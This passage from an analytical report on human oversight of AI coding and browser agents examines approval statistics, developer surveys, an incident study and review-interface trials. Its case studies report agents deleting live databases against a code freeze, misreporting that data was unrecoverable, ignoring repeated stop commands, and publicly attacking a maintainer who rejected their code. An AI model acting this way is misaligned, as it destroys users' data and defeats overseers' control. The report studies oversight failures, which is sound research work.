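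On the public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement could also mean clicking "approve" without reading. Even so, people seem less involved in the work that is hardest to check.

### Longer runs

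Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth was in a small number of ambitious jobs.

Run length increased smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each better model if capability alone determined it, and concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The pattern fits Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy and capability are separable, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and users may have adopted each new model gradually. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

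A user may read the log throughout a long run, so a long run isn't necessarily unsupervised. Fewer interventions don't prove neglect either, because people who get better results have less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### What users approve and what they switch off

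Anthropic published further figures in March and August 2026, in its two articles about the automated check.

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved, as reported in March | 93% |
| Permission prompts approved, as reported in August | 97% |
| Plans rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
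| Interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed | 25% |

Neither article explains how the company counted approvals, so the rise from 93% to 97% may partly reflect a change in method. If the figures are comparable, the refusal rate more than halved. Standing permissions should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove prompts that users would have approved anyway. The rise therefore suggests either that the agent made fewer unwanted requests or that users became less careful.

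The rules that users write are often much broader than they look. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic calls such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. It reports that 5% allow every command outright and another 43% have a rule like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent almost unlimited permission. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half of that group had, or roughly a quarter of all users. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

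Anthropic wrote in March that many users set up blanket approval rules for convenience. Someone who allows all Python commands to avoid repeatedly approving one harmless script may not realise how much else the rule permits. The agent still asks before some actions but can do the same things through Python without asking, so the remaining prompts give the user a misleading sense of control.

The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it counts both a person who once clicked "don't ask again" for a single command and one who bypasses every prompt every day. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is better evidence of regular behaviour. The approval rate excludes those sessions because they have no prompts.

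### Why a 97% approval rate says little about care

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively", but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Attentive users would approve safe commands too, so the rate is nearly useless as a measure of attention.

Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses anyway, perhaps because the agent has picked the wrong file. The approval rate is then

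1 − [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and that every reviewer refuses 3% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never notices danger | 0 of 100 | 2,997 of 99,900 | 97.0% |
| Catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | 14 of 100 | 2,997 of 99,900 | 97.0% |
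| Catches everything | 100 of 100 | 2,997 of 99,900 | 96.9% |

The approval rates of the best and worst possible reviewers differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Small differences in *f*, the share of harmless requests refused, would completely hide this gap. A perfect reviewer who never refused a harmless request would approve 99.9% of requests, so an approval rate above 97% could even accompany better review.

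The approval rate is probably not very informative, because harmful requests are probably uncommon. In the February study, only 0.8% of actions on the public API appeared to be irreversible, and many irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email, are what the user wants. The rate would be informative if harmful requests were common. For example, if one request in ten were harmful, users who approved 97% of all requests would have to be approving at least seven in ten of the harmful ones.

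Anthropic could learn more from the same records by running its automated check on prompts that users had already answered. If users refused flagged requests no more often than others, they probably weren't telling the two apart. This would be a rough test because the check makes mistakes.

### Why people reject plans more often

Users of the same product rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. Many will read a request and object to it when it contains something they can judge.

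Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each user message set off around ten actions on average. A person who has chosen what to build may have a firm view of the plan but no opinion about an individual command.

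However, the gap doesn't prove that people examine prompts less carefully, because a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it over any one of them. If a plan contains 16 independent choices and the user would refuse each one 3% of the time, the user has a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, chance of rejecting the plan. Someone who gave every choice the same attention could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

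Rejecting a plan may also be less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent has not started work and can revise the plan. People who ask for a plan have shown that they want to review one, whereas prompts also appear for people who don't want them. The 39% is good evidence that users are willing to intervene in plans, but not that they reject the right ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

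### Disengagement or a different way of supervising

Anthropic has explained its users' behaviour in two ways. Its August article describes manual approval as a habit that has lost much of its value. In February, it interpreted a rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". It argued that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Both accounts can be true, since the first concerns people who still answer prompts and the second people who have turned them off. Both also support showing fewer prompts, which is in Anthropic's commercial interest.

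An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because the user has to notice something before stopping the agent. But users often interrupt for reasons other than danger. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Preventing a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons Anthropic listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

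Users can interrupt an agent more often and still intervene less overall. A user who answers five prompts per turn (an assumed figure) and refuses 3% of them will refuse at least one in about 14% of turns. Switching to auto-approve eliminates those refusals, and raising the interruption rate from 5% to 9% would not make up for them. Many of the lost refusals may have served no purpose, but interruptions and refusals still need to be counted together. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions even if their attention stayed the same.

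Users choose their own settings, so the records can't separate the effect of a setting from the kind of person who selects it. Someone may turn off prompts because they are careless, because they have a sandbox, or because they prefer to read the finished code. If auto-approve sessions then have more interruptions or fewer errors, the setting may not be the cause. The original default also pushed beginners towards manual approval, as Anthropic acknowledges, so part of the change with experience may come from people discovering that they could use auto-approve.

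To isolate the effect, Anthropic would have to assign the setting at random. Its change of default in August 2026 allows a weaker test. The new default applied immediately to new sessions on individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers initially had to opt in. Comparing how behaviour changed in the two groups could reveal something about the default's effect, though people who had already chosen a setting kept it.

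### Records from outside Anthropic

Some of these patterns look different in an independent dataset. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents on public projects. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

Depending on their working style, these developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. This is compatible with the rise that Anthropic found, because Anthropic compared new users with experienced ones, while Baumann and colleagues followed a changing group of developers over time. But it does not independently support the idea that interruptions rise with experience. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was 55 minutes, close to Anthropic's figure.

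The datasets differ more clearly in how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it.

Most of the developers' objections came after the agent had finished a turn. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or 50% including interruptions. The rate was much the same in "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers saved to the project, so people who write almost no code themselves do not simply accept everything they receive. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months.

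That is the best evidence here against the view that users have disengaged, but complaints of this kind show only that people react to visible failures. A developer can report that a program crashes without having read any of its code. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the participants who missed silent defects also reacted to visible failures.

Baumann and colleagues also ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each saved change. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code people wrote themselves. The gap appeared despite frequent pushback, but it doesn't measure the effect of weaker review, because vibe-coding sessions may have involved less skilled developers or different kinds of project. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions and 56% when they shared the writing with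 the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could mean either that the agent's code was better or that developers looked less closely.

### How developers say they supervise agents

Logs record what people clicked but rarely why. Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews with developers in July and August 2025, shortly before Anthropic's data on experience begin. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, 12 used agents daily, and 12 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

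Before a job, some of the developers wrote detailed instructions about the project, while others kept the default settings. When planning with the agent, the developers split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the few crucial lines by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding the task.

Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who opened the log tended to skim it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made close watching less necessary, because the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result. Developers discussed reviewing the finished work more than any other form of oversight.

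The interviews fit poorly with the idea that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. Developers noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One found that redirecting the agent halfway through didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. Anthropic would presumably count that as an interruption, but the developer need not have been following the agent's actions. The interviews are from 2025, however, and people may monitor more closely now that agents take on longer jobs.

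Developers also found it hard to review finished work. They understood the agent's code less well than their own, and one spent a long time working out how to change just a font size. When they asked the agent to fix one problem, it might alter other parts of the program, so they had to review everything again.

### Four shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope with this work. The researchers consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations to too much material, and most can catch some kinds of error.

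Several developers relied on the plan to predict what the agent would do. One read the plan and objected to anything they disliked, but ignored the intermediate steps, explaining, "I don't care what it does in between." Reviewing the plan can reveal a bad approach, but not whether an agent departs from a good plan, as the agent in the experiment by He and colleagues often did when it booked the trip to Japan.

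Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One found test results much easier to review than code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code, because the agent could rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. That argument depends on the tests covering everything the user wants, and the tests for the billing code that ignored refunds did not do so.

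As a third shortcut, developers skimmed file names, the list of functions or the agent's summary of its changes, and looked further only if something seemed odd. One compared the agent's explanations with its work and was satisfied when they matched. But the explanation may be wrong, and another developer estimated that this happened about 10% of the time. Skimming can reveal a missing file but probably not a "less than or equal to" that should be "less than".

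Finally, developers trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge it. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer had put in real effort, but did not know Go well enough to reject the code for many kinds of error. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing two agents' answers can expose a careless mistake by one of them, but both may share a misunderstanding.

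### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Someone who reviews an agent's code thoroughly may still approve its commands without reading them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

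Reading the code does not make up for this, because a harmful command may leave no trace in it. But the 61% includes anyone who freely approves even one type of action, so a developer who lets the agent read ordinary project files and examines everything else would also be counted.

Developers who reported giving their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. This is the most direct link between autonomy and unexamined approval in the evidence from everyday use, but it is only a correlation, and developers who trust their agents more might do both. Reported autonomy varied more between developers than between activities, which suggests that personal preference matters more than the task. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were also more likely to approve without close review. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the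 result gives little reason to expect that awareness alone will make people careful.

Wu and colleagues had planned to use the five levels of Feng and colleagues in the survey, but people who tried an early version found the levels slow and difficult to interpret. The final version instead asked respondents to choose a point on a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Respondents may have understood that scale in different ways.

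### Confidence and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a broader group about when they think critically about an AI system's output. The 319 participants came from many occupations and used generative AI at work at least once a week, and nearly all used ChatGPT. They described 936 tasks and reported some critical thinking in 59% of them, for example by checking a claim against another source or editing a draft to suit its readers.

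People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each additional point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with roughly half the odds, enough to lower a worker's chance of reporting critical thinking from 60% to about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task were more likely to report critical thinking, with odds about 30% higher for each point. General trust in AI made no detectable difference after Lee and colleagues accounted for confidence in the particular task.

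The workers' explanations resemble the developers'. Some considered the task trivial or relied on the AI to do it well. Others couldn't judge the answer. A sales representative with a daily quota said using AI saved time and left little room to think about the result. In some jobs, then, telling people to review more carefully would conflict with their reason for using AI.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their survey does not establish causation. Confidence in the AI may make people check less. That confidence may also be justified, if the AI is better at the tasks in which people trust it. Most of these tasks involved text from a chatbot, which a person can edit before using, so the figures do not apply to approving an agent's commands.

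### What self-reports miss

All these accounts depend on people knowing how well they checked. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused doing less work with doing less critical thinking, especially when they were satisfied with the answer. Self-confidence in their survey is also subjective and may not match a worker's actual skill. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues each had to decide what counted as "close review", which might range from reading every argument in a command to pausing before clicking.

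Reviewers may also describe what they intend to do rather than what they actually do. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers reviewed code labelled as the work of a language model. They looked at it for longer, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their behaviour did not match their stated intentions, so an interviewer who heard only those intentions would have judged their reviewing too favourably.

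The studies' samples are another limitation. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced users at well-resourced companies, who may supervise better than most people and can afford to run an agent again when it fails. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 responses, discarding 251 of the others because the respondents had finished too quickly. That was reasonable, but it probably also removed some of the people most inclined to click through permission prompts.

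Researchers could learn more by combining usage records with interviews. They could show developers particular approvals from their own logs, ask what they had checked, and compare the answers with how long each prompt had been open and whether the action later caused trouble. None of the studies described here did this. Without such a comparison, a developer's claim to read every command and a log showing 97% approval are both compatible with anything from careful review to hardly any.

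## What incident reports show

Incident reports, unlike usage records, start with a known harm, and the better ones also show what the person in charge was doing at the time. In several of the best-known incidents, which are often cited as examples of rubber-stamping, the agent never gave anyone a chance to refuse.

### A study of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) analysed 695 failures in the interaction between AI agents and the people who used or encountered them. They drew on two public collections of reported cases, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic" and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They dropped 255 of these because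 the case involved no real agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure lay outside the interaction, for example in a dispute over training data.

The researchers screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had left out and found 23 that qualified. If the rest are similar, the search missed about 230 relevant cases, and the 695 are roughly three-quarters of all the relevant cases in the two collections.

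Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. This produced 12 failure modes, and an incident can have several. They also rated the agent's autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high in 242, where the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. The two researchers rated 139 incidents independently and agreed almost perfectly about autonomy (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For the failure modes, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

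| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
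| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
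| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on the agent for support, judgement or work they used to supply themselves | 49 | 5 |

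All 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but they take different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure was usually a mistake in finished work. Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, an error could spread before anyone looked. An agent from the company Lovable reversed an access check, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

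Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's configuration as well as the model, which fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is separable from capability. The finding that every mode occurs at both levels is weaker than it sounds, because the categories are broad and the researchers derived them from mostly low-autonomy cases. They acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Their definition of an agent also covers chatbots, voice assistants and an image generator, so many of the low-autonomy incidents include no action that a user could have approved.

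The two-level rating misses differences that matter for oversight. An agent is rated high autonomy whether its user approves a plan before it starts or only reads a summary afterwards. A coding agent that asks before every edit could arguably get either rating, since its user takes part in each step but only by approving what the agent proposes.

None of the 12 modes is careless approval. Wang and colleagues warn that an approval step can turn into a rubber stamp, but they cite earlier research for this, not any of their 695 incidents.

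### Why the counts are not failure rates

Of the 60 incidents in which nobody could intervene in time, 54 involved high autonomy. It is tempting to conclude that autonomous agents are nine times as likely to fail in this way, but Wang and colleagues refuse to infer frequencies from their counts. The number of reported incidents depends on three things at once:

reported incidents = amount of use × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes public

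Incident collections count reported failures, but they don't show how often agents are used or how likely a failure is to become public, so the counts alone can't establish failure rates. For example, the study has 242 high-autonomy incidents and 453 low-autonomy ones, a ratio of 0.53. Suppose that people use high-autonomy agents a tenth as much as low-autonomy ones. If failures of both kinds are equally likely to become public, high-autonomy agents fail about 5.3 times as often per use. If journalists are ten times as likely to write about a high-autonomy agent's failure, those agents fail only about half as often per use as low-autonomy ones.

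The researchers warn that the collections may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that they rarely include failures that organisations catch internally. The cases run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing old products with new ones.

Incident reports are more useful as case studies. What readers can learn about oversight from each report depends on what the person overseeing the agent was able to do.

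### Supervisors who stopped watching

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, which helps steer and brake but requires the driver to watch the road, had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. According to Wang and colleagues, the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that the driver neither braked nor steered to avoid the lorry. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash.

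A driver can watch the road without touching the wheel, so the 25 seconds do not directly measure attention. But it was a clear day, and an attentive driver would probably have reacted to a lorry across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also blamed the car's design, which it found "allowed prolonged disengagement", New Equipment Digest reported. According to Consumer Reports, the agency found that Tesla shared the blame because it had not restricted where Autopilot could run.

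On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the human operator take over.

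The operator was looking down towards a phone, which had been streaming a video for the whole trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. Investigators used sight lines, street lighting and braking tests to work out that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. Few incident reports contain a calculation like this, and it makes the case strong evidence that better supervision would probably have changed the outcome.

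The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and had no adequate measures against automation complacency. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two operators to one. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, which gave operators some reason to expect another uneventful trip.

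The report calls the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Complacency may explain why looking away felt safe, but a person who streams a video for an entire trip has also decided not to do the job. In both crashes, the driver had to notice a problem without being asked to approve anything. The cases are therefore more like a user who is supposed to follow an agent's log while it runs than one who clicks through permission prompts.

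### Signatures without review

In many US states, a doctor must review an insurance claim before the insurer can reject it for medical reasons. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that they had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

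If the reporting is accurate, these sign-offs were rubber stamps, because a doctor who never opens the file cannot find a reason in it to pay the claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one patient's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the doctors who signed the denials would never learn of most mistakes.

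Cigna replied that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx is simple code-matching that uses no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and patients can appeal. Cigna also says it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims and that its medical directors review those with mismatched codes. The 94% figure does not answer the criticism, because the 1.2-second review time applies to claims the software did not pay. Cigna did not give its own figure for review time in the reply.

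Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. As Courthouse News explains, a ruling at that stage does not decide whether the allegations are true.

PxDx is not an AI agent. A former Cigna executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that having doctors review each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. By that account, the doctors were following the procedure when they signed without looking, so fatigue need not explain what they did. Urging them to be more careful would not have given them time to review each rejection.

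### Agents that never asked

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (Tom's Hardware) quotes the agent's instruction: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission."

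The agent never asked Lemkin to approve the deletion, so he could not have rubber-stamped it. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and no technical barrier stopped the command from running. Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones. It now states in its documentation that, for most apps, the agent can read live data but not change it.

Lemkin's own mistake came after the deletion, when the agent reported that it could not restore the data and he believed it without checking. He later recovered the data manually. Looking back, he told Fortune (2025), "I would have challenged that." His mistake was a brief case of automation bias, but it did not cause the loss.

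A December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also involved an agent acting without a reviewer, although Amazon disputes what the case shows. GeekWire summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes by itself. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

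Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, no customers enquired about it, and any developer tool could have caused the same problem. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both explanations can be true, since someone can give an agent too much access and the agent can then use it badly.

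Published accounts conflict on whether AWS required a second person to check the change. Wang and colleagues write that AWS normally required two people to sign off and that Kiro bypassed this rule by inheriting the engineer's access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that peer review was not mandatory until after the incident, and Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added. In both versions, no second person looked at the change and approved it.

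These cases are poor evidence of rubber-stamping because there was no approval to examine. Lemkin would have lost the database even if he had been more attentive. In another incident described by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent deleted the company PocketOS's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. A director at Meta was watching when an agent started deleting the contents of her inbox. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process, and she lost more than 200 emails. More careful review could not have prevented these losses, but tighter limits on the agents' access or a working stop button might have.

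An earlier approval may have been a rubber stamp, if someone gave the AWS engineer or Kiro broad permissions without considering what they covered. Public accounts do not describe that decision in enough detail to tell.

### Refusals

Human review sometimes stops an agent. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which a human maintainer, someone who decides which changes to accept into a shared software project, refused an agent's harmful contribution.

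Wang and colleagues describe another refusal, in which a maintainer rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Rejecting code for that reason doesn't require reading it closely, so the case does not show whether the maintainer could have found a fault in the code. The case probably entered the collections only because of the post, since the rejection alone would not have been an incident.

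### What the records leave out

Incident collections cannot show how often review works, because a successful review usually prevents the incident. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 harmful requests. Whether they stop 900 of them or only 100, the incident reports will cover only requests they failed to stop.

Incident reports also leave out near misses. Journalists have nothing to report when a user stops an agent just before it deletes a folder, or when a user approves 500 commands without reading them and all of them are harmless. The second case may be the most common form of rubber-stamping.

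Even when failures are reported, the reports lack the details needed to judge the human review. According to Wang and colleagues, neither collection records the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. For the incident involving Replit's agent, the AI Incident Database lists the developer, the deployer, who was harmed and the number of press reports, which help identify the case but provide little information about its oversight.

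Some records are also unreliable. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although engineers had reportedly allowed it to make changes. The entry also counts at least two AWS outages, while Amazon calls the claim of a second one "entirely false". Companies' internal records may not settle such disputes. According to Fortune (2026), an Amazon document about a later series of incidents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

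The most important omission from these accounts of agent incidents is what the approver saw. None of them reproduces a permission prompt that someone approved. To identify a rubber stamp, an investigator would need to know the exact text of the request, how long it was on the screen, how many other requests the person had just answered, and whether they could realistically have refused. The Tempe investigators had comparable evidence, including video of the operator, phone records and the vehicle's sensor data. Accounts of the Replit deletion rely heavily on Lemkin's posts and on the agent's replies to questions about it. One reply attributed the deletion to panic, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

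## Trials of interfaces meant to improve review

Unlike incident investigators, researchers testing an interface decide what its users see, so they can measure whether a new display, question or warning helps people catch more errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. For each job, the agent records its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

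### The price of an aquarium pass

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once with Magentic-UI's existing display. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year.

The saving is four times the cost of a day's tickets, minus the cost of the passes. If the agent guesses the five-year-old's ticket price $5 too low, its answer is $20 too low, but nothing about it looks odd.

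Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often (six times), the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the agent decided how to account for this when the user should have. The three participants who spotted this each wanted a different calculation, such as using the average price or only weekend prices.

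Participants found the record long and repetitive, and some noticed problems but ignored them. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The record could also be wrong. In another task, it listed three items added to a food order when the basket contained two, and the participant believed it.

### Three ways to summarise the work

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written account of the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family did not want guest passes.

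Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the summaries to judge whether the results of finished jobs were correct. They could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as the right answer for some jobs.

| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
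| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each design was tested on its own set of jobs, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. The result was a good reason to test the specification further, but it can't show how much better the specification is than the other designs.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well the displays worked. Some participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the full record came first on average, even though people using it in the first study had missed most of the aquarium errors.

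### Why a reasonable process persuades people

The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done the job similarly.

A flowchart of the aquarium job might list four steps: find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, multiply by four visits, and subtract. Those steps are correct whether the agent found the youth price or made it up, so the flowchart wouldn't reveal a mistake in how the agent carried out one of them. Developers who rely on an agent's plan to predict its work risk missing the same kind of mistake.

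The mere presence of evidence could persuade participants. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have used to decide. Another observed that an agent's citations direct the reader to the sources the agent chose, when other sources might give a different answer.

Seeing the process helped when a step was missing. One participant realised that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, even though the job required it to. Some participants struggled with the specification because it separated the facts from the order of events. They went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design.

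### Quicker reviews and misplaced confidence

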